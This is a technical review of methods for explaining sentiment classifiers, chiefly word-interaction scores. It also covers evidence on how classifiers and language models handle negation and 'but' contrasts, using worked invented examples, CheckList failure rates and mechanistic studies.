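The masking version of Symbolic XAI assumes that the output is zero when every word is masked, so Schnake and colleagues write the single-word term as v(word) and the pair term as v(both) − v(first) − v(second), leaving out v(neither). The invented classifier has a base value of 0.4, so this omission changes every term.

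| Term | Base value kept separate | Base value assumed to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | +0.4 | – |
| "not" | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| "bad" | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| "not" and "bad" together | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| Total | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The short formulas add the base value to each single word's score and subtract it from each pair's score. This error is easy to miss because the total is still right.

A base value of 0.4 distorts the interactions only slightly, but DistilBERT's base value for the review that mentions *The Fisher King* is −2.17, so the short formula would raise every pair's interaction by 2.17. Even two words that the classifier ignores would seem to interact positively, and a researcher looking for negation could mistake this for a sign that the classifier reads "not bad" correctly. The word scores would also hide a classifier's lean toward one label. Subtracting the base value from every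 output before computing the terms, and reporting that value separately, fixes both problems.

### Negations inside an LSTM

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) presents another way to isolate a phrase without deleting anything. At each step of an LSTM, the method, called contextual decomposition, splits the network's running summary of the sentence into a part that comes from the chosen phrase alone and a part that involves any other word. The output layer then turns the first part into a score for the phrase.

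The split is hard to make because an LSTM passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, and tanh(a + b) is not tanh(a) + tanh(b). Contextual decomposition gives a the share

½ × [tanh(a) − tanh(0) + tanh(a + b) − tanh(b)],

which averages the effect of adding a first and adding it second. This is the Shapley calculation for two players, applied inside the network rather than to the words of the input. Where the LSTM multiplies two such sums, the products that mix the phrase with outside words go into the second part.

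Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on the two-class treebank, where it reached 87.2% accuracy. They searched the training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that open with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". For each phrase, they subtracted the scores of the negation word and the part it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The results for negated criticism were clearly separate from those for negated praise, and both lay at the outer edges of the range for word combinations in general. Interactions computed from leave-one-out scores detected some of the negations, but the two groups overlapped around zero.

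That overlap counts against leave-one-out only if the LSTM negated those phrases. Murdoch and colleagues sorted the phrases by the human raters' labels, and if the network failed to negate a phrase, a faithful interaction score might well be near zero. The clean separation is still good evidence that the LSTM had learned to treat the two kinds of negation differently, because a method that uses only the network's internal values is unlikely to produce it by chance.

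The method also identified praise within a negative phrase. In "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Both results can be correct, because the other methods measure the word in its context.

### Integrated Hessians

Contextual decomposition does not carry over easily to networks with attention, such as BERT. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, offer a method for those networks, which they call Integrated Hessians. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which fades the real input in from a blank one. The score for "bad" is itself a quantity that changes as "not" fades in, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to the score. For two different features i and j the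 result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

where x is the real input, x′ the blank one, and α and β run from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how much feature j changes the effect of feature i. All the Γ values, including those that pair a feature with itself, add up to the difference between the outputs for the real and the blank input.

Many networks are built from straight-line pieces, on which every second derivative is zero, so the formula would give every interaction a score of zero. Janizek and colleagues replace the corners between the pieces with smooth curves. This change needs no retraining and barely affects the outputs.

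They compared two classifiers trained on the treebank. DistilBERT reached 90.7% accuracy on the development set. A convolutional network, which responds to short runs of neighbouring words and had no pretraining, reached 82%. DistilBERT gave "this movie was not bad" a 98.2% probability of being positive, and the convolutional network gave it a 97.6% probability of being negative, or about +4.0 and −3.7 in log-odds. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, even though "bad" was negative. The convolutional network mostly showed negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". The interactions help explain why the two classifiers disagree, but the comparison covers only one sentence.

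Another of their examples shows why the sign of an interaction alone is poor evidence. In a review that described one film with several negative adjectives, the adjectives interacted positively with each other because each additional one had less effect.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, point out that Integrated Hessians varies both features together and so wrongly counts part of their interaction in their individual scores. In the function x₁ + x₁x₂², only the first term belongs to one feature alone, but the method assigns just four ninths of the product to the interaction and the rest to x₁ and x₂ separately. It also gave the minus sign a score of its own in a small network trained to add whole numbers, where the sign should have no effect until a number follows it. "Not" works much like the minus sign, so the method may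 understate how much the effect of "not" depends on the next word.

Their alternative is to measure how much one word changes another word's score while the second word stays in place. Unlike a pair score, this could in principle show which word acts on the other, as "not" grammatically acts on "bad". But when the underlying scores are Shapley values, the effect is by definition equal in both directions. "Not" changes the score of "bad" by +2.5, from −3.0 to −0.5, and "bad" changes the score of "not" by the same amount. Versions based on gradients or attention can give different values for the two directions. Baniecki and colleagues tried one of these on Google's Gemma 3 language model, using prompts in which people had marked interacting words, including negations. They describe this as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

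### Interactions in long reviews

Until 2025, methods that listed interactions between words by trying every combination could handle about 20 words. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced that year, handles about 1,000. In their opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", scores for individual words treat both "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the two as a double negative.

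The method relies on the observation that most predictions depend on only a few combinations, each made up of a few words. It chooses which words to remove using an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing garbled messages, so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. For a text of 100 words, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when many combinations matter at once.

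Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important combinations are usually nested, meaning that when a group of three words matters, the pairs within it tend to matter too. On film reviews, more than 80% of the groups one word smaller than an important group were also important. Decision trees capture such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to reproduce the classifier's outputs on masked versions of the text and reads the interactions off the trees. For a DistilBERT classifier and IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms described the outputs as well as the full set did. Running time fell by only about a factor of three, because DistilBERT is already fast to run.

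The most accurate method of this kind is ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). It also imitates the model with trees, but calculates the interactions from them much faster and can then estimate and correct for what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and the best earlier method, often by orders of magnitude. The correction can make the estimates worse for long texts, because its random error grows with the number of words. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, which would include most treebank sentences.

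Broken sentences are still a problem. ProxySPEX masks words at random, so a masked version of a 300-word review lacks about 150 words on average. Its faithfulness score measures how well the trees predict the classifier's output on other texts masked in the same way. Butler and colleagues show that these predictions are much more accurate with interactions than with word scores alone, but an interaction that appears only when half the review is missing may not affect the original prediction.

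### When word scores are enough

The usual objection is that people can read 20 word scores but not 190 pair scores. Advocates of interaction scores largely agree. Kang and colleagues admit that going through interactions by hand is slow, and Baniecki and colleagues write that interactions inevitably place a greater burden on both the user and the computer.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) proved in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that no explanation restricted to a simple form can match every complex model on every set of removals. Word scores alone, for example, cannot match all the outputs for "not bad" and its parts. The base value plus the Shapley values of the words present (+1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad") equals the output for the empty text and for the full phrase. But this sum is +1.9 for "not" alone, where the output is −0.6, and −0.1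 for "bad" alone, where the output is −2.6. Both predictions are off by 2.5, half the interaction. A pair term removes these errors, but in longer texts interactions among three or more words can still cause errors.

Scores for single words are enough when the question is about a single edit. For example, the leave-one-out score for a country's name shows whether the prediction depends on that name. Word scores are also enough when the words' separate effects add up to roughly their combined effect. A rough check is to compare the sum of the leave-one-out scores with the difference between the full output and the base value, which takes 22 runs for a 20-word sentence. Both "not bad" (6.0 against 1.0) and "great, wonderful" (0.4 against 3.2) fail this check. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the discrepancies caused by a negation and a repeated compliment in the same review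 can cancel out.

Using word scores to decide which pairs to examine is risky. Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by computing interactions only among words that already have high scores. But if "bad" had an effect of −2.5 on its own and its interaction with "not" were still 5.0, the Shapley value of "bad" would be zero, and the filter would discard it. Grammar is a better guide for negation, since it usually shows which word "not" modifies. A researcher can then measure that one pair with four runs of the classifier and skip the other 189.

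## Whether sentiment classifiers handle negation

Researchers can study how a classifier handles negation by explaining its predictions on single sentences, or by writing many sentences with known answers and counting the mistakes. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) give an example of the first approach in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, which describes a tool developed at Google for inspecting language models in a web browser. They loaded a BERT classifier and the treebank's development sentences, then searched for the word "not". BERT had labelled all 56 matching sentences correctly.

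The result surprised Tenney and colleagues, who wanted to know whether it was robust. They picked one of the negative reviews, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", in whose heat-maps "not" and "ultimate" appeared important to the prediction. When they removed "not", BERT's prediction became strongly positive. When they restored "not" and replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it was mildly positive.

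### What a high score on "not" proves

A large score for "not" means the prediction depends on the word, but classifiers can depend on it for different reasons. One classifier might negate whatever follows "not", while another might treat "not" as a criticism in itself. Their log-odds (invented here) could be as follows.

| Sentence | Classifier that negates | Classifier that treats "not" as a criticism |
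|---|---|---|
| It's the ultimate gangster movie | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| It's not the ultimate gangster movie | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| It's the worst gangster movie | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| It's not the worst gangster movie | +0.5 | −10.0 |

The leave-one-out score of "not" in the second sentence, with "positive" as the target, is −6.0 for both classifiers, so a heat-map would colour the word identically. Both classifiers also label the sentence correctly. Only the last sentence distinguishes the classifiers. In the first classifier, "not" lowers the log-odds by 6.0 next to "ultimate" and raises them by 4.5 next to "worst". In the second classifier, it lowers them by 6.0 both times.

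The edit that put "worst" in the sentence is therefore much better evidence than the heat-map of whether the classifier handles negation. It tests for an interaction between words, and because it swaps one word for another, every input is a complete sentence.

Heat-maps based on gradients support even weaker conclusions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, score a word by how fast the output changes as its vector changes. They ignore the direction of the change, so the score does not show whether "not" pushed the prediction up or down. The score can also miss the decisive words. One sentence opened with "I hate the movie" and went on to praise the plot. A plain recurrent network correctly labelled it very negative, yet only the praise had high scores.

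The edited gangster sentence is a single case. "Not the worst" is also a stock phrase, which BERT could have learned as a unit without learning how "not" works in general.

The perfect score on 56 sentences does not rule out occasional errors. A classifier that mislabelled one in twenty such sentences would still get all 56 right about 6% of the time. A search for "not" also misses sentences that use "never" or "isn't".

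### The case for controlled tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that developers should not rely on test sentences from the same source as the training data. These share the training data's biases, so accuracy on them can overstate how well a model will do in use. Developers also can't tell from a single accuracy figure where the model fails. Software engineers have long tested programs one capability at a time without looking at the code, and the paper's method and software package, CheckList, applies this practice to language models. The tests need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a company's paid service.

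CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as a typing error or a different place name.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction one way or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive.

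The last two compare outputs before and after an edit, as a leave-one-out score does, but they also require the tester to say in advance what a competent classifier would do. The result can therefore count against the classifier. A surprising leave-one-out score doesn't by itself, because it could be a correct description of an unfamiliar computation.

The negation tests are minimum functionality tests, and most of their sentences come from templates. One template has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, as in "I didn't love the flight," and the software fills them with every combination of words from its lists. Google's commercial service failed 76.4% of these tests.

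Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger set of tests in November 2019 on services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2, with accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The figures below are failure rates in per cent.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
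| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Criticism negated at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Praise negated from a distance: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Neutral statement: "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
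| Negated neutral statement: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The rows with neutral statements need careful reading because SST-2 classifiers have no neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, which is between −0.69 and +0.69 in log-odds. BERT failed 94.6% of the neutral statements without negation, so little of its 98.4% failure rate on the negated ones can be attributed to negation. The commercial services can report neutral sentiment, and they usually recognised the plain statements as neutral. Their failure rates were 32 to 69 percentage points higher on the negated statements, as one would expect if they treat "not" as a criticism, like the second invented classifier.

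The test for negated criticism is lenient because it accepts either "positive" or "neutral" as correct. BERT could give "The food is not poor" log-odds of −0.5 and still pass. It failed on 13.2% of the sentences, all of which it scored as clearly negative.

The team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier had tested it extensively but still found new bugs when they used CheckList. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

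### Passing 56 sentences and failing templates

The two studies used separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, but a single classifier could produce both results because natural reviews and templates contain different kinds of negation. In the gangster sentence, "not" comes two words before "ultimate". In the templates that BERT failed most often, the negation comes after the criticism it cancels or is several words away from the praise. A classifier that learned to combine "not" with the next few words would do well on the reviews and badly on those templates.

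A classifier can also label natural sentences correctly without handling negation properly. Earlier research cited in *Revisiting subword tokenization* found that negation is a strong sign of negative sentiment, so a classifier that treats "not" as mildly negative will label many reviews correctly. In other sentences, the rest of the review is enough to determine the label. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, cite analyses of standard language-understanding datasets that found that negations were scarce and that removing them often left the correct answer unchanged.

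Applying the two edits from the gangster sentence to all 56 sentences would show how many of them test negation. If removing "not" changes neither the correct label nor the prediction, a correct prediction on the original sentence is little evidence that the classifier handles negation. If the correct label does change, the original and edited sentences form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

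Templates also have weaknesses. A classifier that cannot process one construction will misclassify almost every sentence built from it, so the 84.8% failure rate measures how BERT handles that construction, not the share of negated reviews it gets wrong. Few reviewers write "given it's a Tuesday". The sentences are also about airlines, while BERT's training labels were for film reviews. The change of subject cannot be the main cause of the failures, however, because BERT made no mistakes on airline sentences with a plain opinion.

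RoBERTa's results show that fine-tuning on SST-2 does not inevitably cause these failures. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. It failed only 7.2% of the sentences that negate a criticism at the end, but 30.2% of those in which the negation is far from the praise it negates. More labelled data did not remove the problem. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested a DistilBERT classifier and SiEBERT, a large RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets. SiEBERT scored 92.4% on the SST-2 validation sentences and DistilBERT scored 91.0%, but both failed consistently on negation.

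BERT learns little about the word "not" from pretraining alone. In an example from Rezaei and Blanco, it predicts "dog" for the gap in both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___". This could affect explanations that use BERT to replace a removed word, since the replacements it predicts after "not" may fit the sentence better without "not".

A sentiment classifier must learn much of how negation works from labelled examples, and labels on short phrases help. Socher and colleagues' best model classified 79.8% of sentences correctly when trained with labels on whole sentences only, and 85.4% when trained with labels on every phrase. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning how words combine from sentence labels alone. For instance, a label on "not funny" shows the effect of "not" directly, while with a label on a 20-word sentence, the network has to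 infer which word was responsible for the label.

### Negated praise and negated criticism

Socher and colleagues had tested negation on its own seven years before CheckList. They took 21 positive and 21 negative sentences from the development set, simplified them where necessary, and wrote a negated version of each. They counted the model as correct on a negated positive sentence if its label changed to negative, and on a negated negative sentence if its prediction merely became more positive.

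Their best model was the recursive neural tensor network, which builds a vector for each phrase from the vectors of its two parts. Its formula multiplies the two vectors as well as adding them, so one word can change the effect of another. It passed 71.4% of the tests with negated praise and 81.8% of those with negated criticism. A simpler recursive network without the multiplication passed 33.3% and 45.5%, and a model that only counts words and pairs of neighbouring words passed 19.0% and 27.3%. The standard for negated criticism was lower, so the higher figures do not mean that the models handled it better.

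Many of the test pairs differ in more than negation. The negation of "I just loved every minute of this film" is "I didn't like a single minute of this film", which also replaces "loved" with a weaker verb. In another pair, "a pretty amazing accomplishment" becomes "a failed accomplishment", with no negation word. A classifier could pass that test by treating "failed" as a negative word, without handling negation. Each group has about 21 pairs, so one such pair moves the result by almost five percentage points.

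The different standards reflect an asymmetry in English, since "not good" means bad but "not terrible" doesn't necessarily mean good. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (2014) compared the treebank's human ratings with the simple theory that negation reverses the sign. Under that theory, negating a phrase rated −0.4 on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5 would change its rating to +0.4, so "not terrible" would be strong praise. The theory predicted the ratings poorly, and taking the specific negation word into account improved predictions.

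Linguists explain the asymmetry by markedness, the idea that one end of a scale is the ordinary one. Asking how good a film is doesn't suggest that it is good, but asking how bad it is suggests that it is bad. Li and colleagues found signs of the asymmetry in networks trained on the treebank. When they plotted the networks' vectors for selected phrases, "not good" and "not nice" lay among the negative words, and "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. They conclude that the networks had not learned one fixed operation for "not". But the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a few phrases, and it is also consistent with "not" pulling every phrase toward the negative side.

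A test that checks only labels can therefore fail a classifier that handles negation well. If "terrible" has log-odds of −4.0 and "not terrible" has −0.3, the negation has moved the score nearly to neutral. Many readers would accept that "not terrible" is lukewarm, but the classifier would fail any test that required a positive label. Reporting the change in log-odds together with the final label avoids this problem. For negated praise, requiring the label to change is reasonable.

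### Correct predictions without negation

A classifier can be accurate on reviews full of negations without processing negation. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained a classifier for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 reviews per category, half with one star and half with five. These were logistic regressions, which give every word a fixed weight and add the weights up. All five scored at least 0.90 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

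The word "problems" had one of the strongest positive weights, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had "no problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" had a strongly negative weight. Qu and colleagues explain that customers expect a part to fit, so they mention it mainly when it does not.

These classifiers add up a fixed weight for each word, so "no" could not have changed the effect of "problems". They probably never received "no" or "not" as inputs either, because Qu and colleagues removed very common words before training, and standard lists of such words usually include both. "No problems" would then be the same input as "problems", and both would push the prediction toward "positive".

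A positive score for "problems" can therefore arise in two ways. The invented BERT-like classifier that handles "not bad" correctly gives "bad" a leave-one-out score of +2.0, because the word has that effect after "not". The logistic regression gives "problems" the same positive weight everywhere, including in "constant problems". Both heat-maps are faithful, and a reader who sees only a review with "no problems" cannot tell which kind of classifier produced the score. Comparing that review with a copy that omits "no" (a minimal pair) can distinguish them, since removing "no" should make the review more negative.

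Qu and colleagues think that interaction scores for pairs of words can explain simple cases such as negation, but doubt that they can explain other associations, which depend on longer patterns. "Minutes", for example, appears in praise such as "5 minutes to install" and in complaints such as "broke within minutes". In their study of 300 people, a chart of how often a word occurred in positive and negative reviews let participants identify which sentiment the word predicted, but participants did not find the chart understandable or trustworthy. Example reviews and common phrases helped them explain the association.

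A similar shortcut can operate inside a single word. "Incredible" combines a negative prefix with "credible", but in a film review it is praise. *Revisiting subword tokenization* tested the language models GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 on the sentiment of words from a list of 2,089 with negative prefixes or suffixes. The models were almost perfect on the negative words but did poorly on the rest. LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 labelled too many neutral words as negative, and GPT-4 often labelled positive words as neutral. For selected words in Flan-T5, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to prefixes that make a neutral or positive root negative.

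The effect was smaller in whole sentences. On SST-2, the three models were about as accurate on sentences containing such words as on other sentences, though when such words were present, they did better on negative sentences than on positive ones. Replacing words like "uninteresting" with "not interesting" lowered accuracy slightly. A prefix therefore seems to be a stronger cue than a separate "not", but the comparison is limited because the sentences contained many other signs of sentiment. The wording can matter more in other tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models' accuracy on the same yes-or-no questions differed greatly depending on whether a prefix or "not" expressed the negation.

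### Failure rates of newer models

Large language models make fewer mistakes on sentiment tests with negation than commercial services did in 2019, although the tests differed. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList to models prompted with instructions and examples. They edited 50 chat messages by hand and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each one positive, negative or neutral.

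| Failure rate | GPT-4o, negation | GPT-4o, synonyms | Gemini, negation | Gemini, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 12% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| One example | 12% | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| Several examples | 10% | 12% | 20% | 16% |

The synonym test is a useful comparison because it does not involve negation. GPT-4o failed slightly more often when a synonym replaced a word than when a negation did, so its mistakes on the negation test may only reflect its usual error rate. Gemini's results do not show a consistent difference. With 50 messages, each mistake counts for two percentage points.

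It is also unclear how much negation the test contains. Racharak and colleagues define the expected answer as one that reverses or adjusts the original sentiment, but in their example "I'm so tired" becomes "I'm so not energetic". Both sentences are negative, so a model that treated "not" as a sign of negative sentiment would pass.

The same models did much worse when negation appeared in factual questions. Without supporting text, GPT-4o failed 32% to 40% of the negated questions and Gemini failed 38% to 40%. A reader can use many clues to tell whether a review is favourable, but the answer to a question about whether something would be "not uncommon" depends on every word.

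Even the models of 2026 often mishandle negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing tests, adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to one question in each pair. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", any city except Madrid is a correct answer. When a model had answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it changed its answer for the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

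These rates don't measure how often models fail on negation in sentiment. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant, whereas "not good" is ordinary in a review. The result does show that scale and instruction-following have not solved negation in general, which is a reason to test new models on sentiment directly.

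### How language models compute negation

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what "not" does. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, start from the same observation as advocates of interaction scores. For many factual questions, each word in the prompt independently favours certain answers, and the model adds up the evidence. "Not" can apply to any concept, so it favours no particular answer by itself. A model cannot complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by adding what "not" suggests to what "amphibian" suggests.

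Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of such prompts, with and without the negation, and gave each model a choice of two answers. Six openly available models chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of those with it. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding the negation moved the model's preference toward the right answer by any amount. It was 95% to 98%.

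Adding "not" thus nearly always shifts the models' predictions in the right direction, but often by too little. Suppose that "frog" leads "mammal" by 5.0 in log-odds after "An animal that is an amphibian is a", and that adding "not" reduces the lead to 1.0. The model still ranks "frog" above "mammal", which is now the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words commonly associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". To block this, they stopped the last position in the prompt from drawing on most earlier words in those layers, which raised accuracy on negated prompts from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral and from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1. They chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the gain, so the improvement on new prompts may be smaller.

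They then examined how Llama and Mistral arrive at correct answers:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the word it negates.
2. In the middle layers, attention passes a combined representation of the negated phrase to the last position. For "not gas", this representation promotes the word "solid".
3. The same layers also suppress words related to the negated concept, though less strongly.
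4. Later layers turn the combined representation into an answer.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for more than 80% of the prompts, the words most strongly promoted in Llama included some related to the negated phrase. For just over 30%, the most strongly suppressed words included some related to the original concept. Another language model judged which words were related, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement.

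Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In Google's Gemma 3, they found that "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid". Other heads strengthen information about the type of answer required, and certain neurons promote a favourite of that type, such as "Paris". The mechanism fails when the suppression is too weak, which happens more often when the model was confident of the original answer. It also fails when the favourite is the original answer. In both accounts, models promote an alternative, but the accounts differ on how much it depends on what the prompt negates. "Solid" follows from "not gas", whereas the model would promote "Paris" in prompts about many different capitals.

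If "not" works by weakening the retrieval of "Madrid" or by combining with "gas", its effect on the output must depend on which other words are present, so either mechanism supports the interaction account.

Yoon and colleagues found that negation changed the network's internal vector at the last position in much the same direction whatever the question, with an average similarity of 0.85 to the mean change, where 1 would be identical. When they subtracted this common direction, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. "Not" can therefore add nearly the same signal every time, yet its effect can still depend on the rest of the question, because later layers combine the two. Finding a single "negation direction" in a sentiment classifier would not show that "not" has a fixed effect on its predictions.

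In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that handle negation in a much smaller and older model. Using a subset of 12,000 pairs of sentences, they found that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 had most of the effect, while switching off random heads did almost nothing. Switching off the important heads moved their negation score in one direction on their own template sentences and slightly in the other direction on an outside collection of natural sentences. The score is hard to interpret because it counts a model as correct when the same continuation becomes more likely after a negated opening, for example when "jump" is more likely after "cannot" than after "can".

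All three studies used models that predict the next word, and none tested sentiment. A fine-tuned BERT reads in both directions and has only two outputs, so it may compute negation differently. The closest evidence for sentiment classifiers still comes from the interactions researchers measured in an LSTM and in a handful of sentences given to BERT and DistilBERT.

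## Whether sentiment classifiers handle contrast

In an "A but B" sentence, B usually decides the overall sentiment. For example, "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" is negative overall. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) report in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* that such sentences make up 11.5% of the SST-2 test set. The rule that B decides applies only to the label of the whole sentence. A can still soften the sentiment, so a classifier can follow the rule and give A some weight.

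### Removing clauses instead of words

Word scores are hard to interpret in sentences with contrast. In "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess", a heat-map will probably colour "superb" as praise and "mess" as criticism, whether or not "but" affects the classifier. Deleting either word also leaves a broken clause, such as "the plot is a". Deleting a whole clause is less of a problem, because the remaining text is usually grammatical and similar to many phrases in the SST-2 training data.

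Suppose that a classifier gives the following log-odds (invented, as before).

| Text | Removed | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess | nothing | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| but the plot is a mess | A | −2.9 | 0.05 |
| The acting is superb, but | B | +3.1 | 0.96 |
| The acting is superb, the plot is a mess | "but" | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| the plot is a mess | A and "but" | −2.9 | 0.05 |

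With "but", clause A contributes −2.0 − (−2.9) = +0.9. Without "but", it contributes −0.6 − (−2.9) = +2.3. "But" therefore reduces the effect of the praise by 1.4, to less than half. Clause B contributes −2.0 − 3.1 = −5.1 and easily outweighs A.

The last row of the table shows that once A is removed, "but" makes no difference, since the log-odds are −2.9 with or without it. Its leave-one-out score is −1.4, however, so a heat-map would wrongly colour it as a criticism. If the classifier did treat "but" as a mildly negative word, "the plot is a mess" might score −1.5, with the other four outputs unchanged. Clause A would then contribute +0.9 with or without "but", so "but" would not weaken it.

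The 1.4 can also be read as "but" strengthening B. If "The acting is superb" scored +3.1 by itself, B would lower the log-odds by 3.7 without "but" and by 5.1 with it. The outputs show that "but" shifts the balance from A to B, but not which clause it acts on. The score for B is also the least reliable of these figures, because "The acting is superb, but" is an incomplete sentence.

Swapping the clauses of a sentence tests how a classifier handles contrast without creating incomplete sentences, as removing words can. A classifier that handles contrast should give "The plot is a mess, but the acting is superb" higher log-odds of being positive than "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess." A classifier that only adds up scores for the clauses would give both versions the same score.

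### Labelling both halves and the whole

In their 2013 paper on the treebank, Socher and colleagues tested how models handle contrast, using 131 test sentences of the form "X but Y" whose halves differed in sentiment, counting neutral as a sentiment. A model passed on a sentence only if it correctly labelled X, Y and the phrase joining "but" to Y. Their recursive neural tensor network passed on 41% of the sentences, a simpler recursive network on 36%, and a model that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words on 27%. The gap between the two networks is about seven sentences.

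These low figures are weak evidence that models handle "but" poorly, because a model also fails an example if it mislabels either half. A model that labelled each of the three parts correctly 75% of the time, independently, would pass about 42% of the examples.

*SentiBERT* (2020) repeated the test with classifiers built on BERT. Three of them passed it on 26.1% to 29.4% of the sentences, and the paper's own design, which adds grammatical structure to BERT, did about one point better. BERT labels whole sentences much more accurately than the 2013 networks, so the lower figures are more likely to come from a difference in scoring than from weaker handling of contrast. A more informative measure would be how often a model labels both halves correctly but still gets the whole sentence wrong.

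### Building the rule into a network

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, tried to teach the rule to a convolutional network. At each training step, they computed a second set of predictions, called the teacher, by moving the network's own predictions toward the label it gave clause B alone. With their formula and settings, the move adds

6b − 3

to the log-odds, where b is the network's probability of "positive" for clause B. Suppose that the network wrongly gives the sentence about the messy plot log-odds of +1.0, but gives "the plot is a mess" a b of 0.05. The adjustment is −2.7, and the teacher's log-odds are −1.7.

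Hu and colleagues then trained the network to match both the true labels and the teacher's predictions, giving the teacher more weight as training went on. This step, called distillation, is supposed to make the network learn the rule. They could also apply the adjustment again to the trained network's predictions, a step called projection.

Distillation raised accuracy on SST-2 from 87.2% to 88.8%, and adding projection raised it to 89.3%. Projection alone reached only 87.9%, so the network seemed to have learned the rule through distillation. A cruder approach, giving the network only the clause after "but", reached 87.3%.

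Krishna and colleagues doubted these figures because a network's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used at the start of training. They trained the original network 100 times on whole sentences, and its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%, a range of 3.7 points and more than twice the 1.6 points that distillation had appeared to add. They then repeated the experiment on phrases and sentences, as Hu and colleagues had done, and averaged over 100 runs.

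| Average accuracy | All test sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| With distillation | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| With projection | 88.73% | 89.56% |
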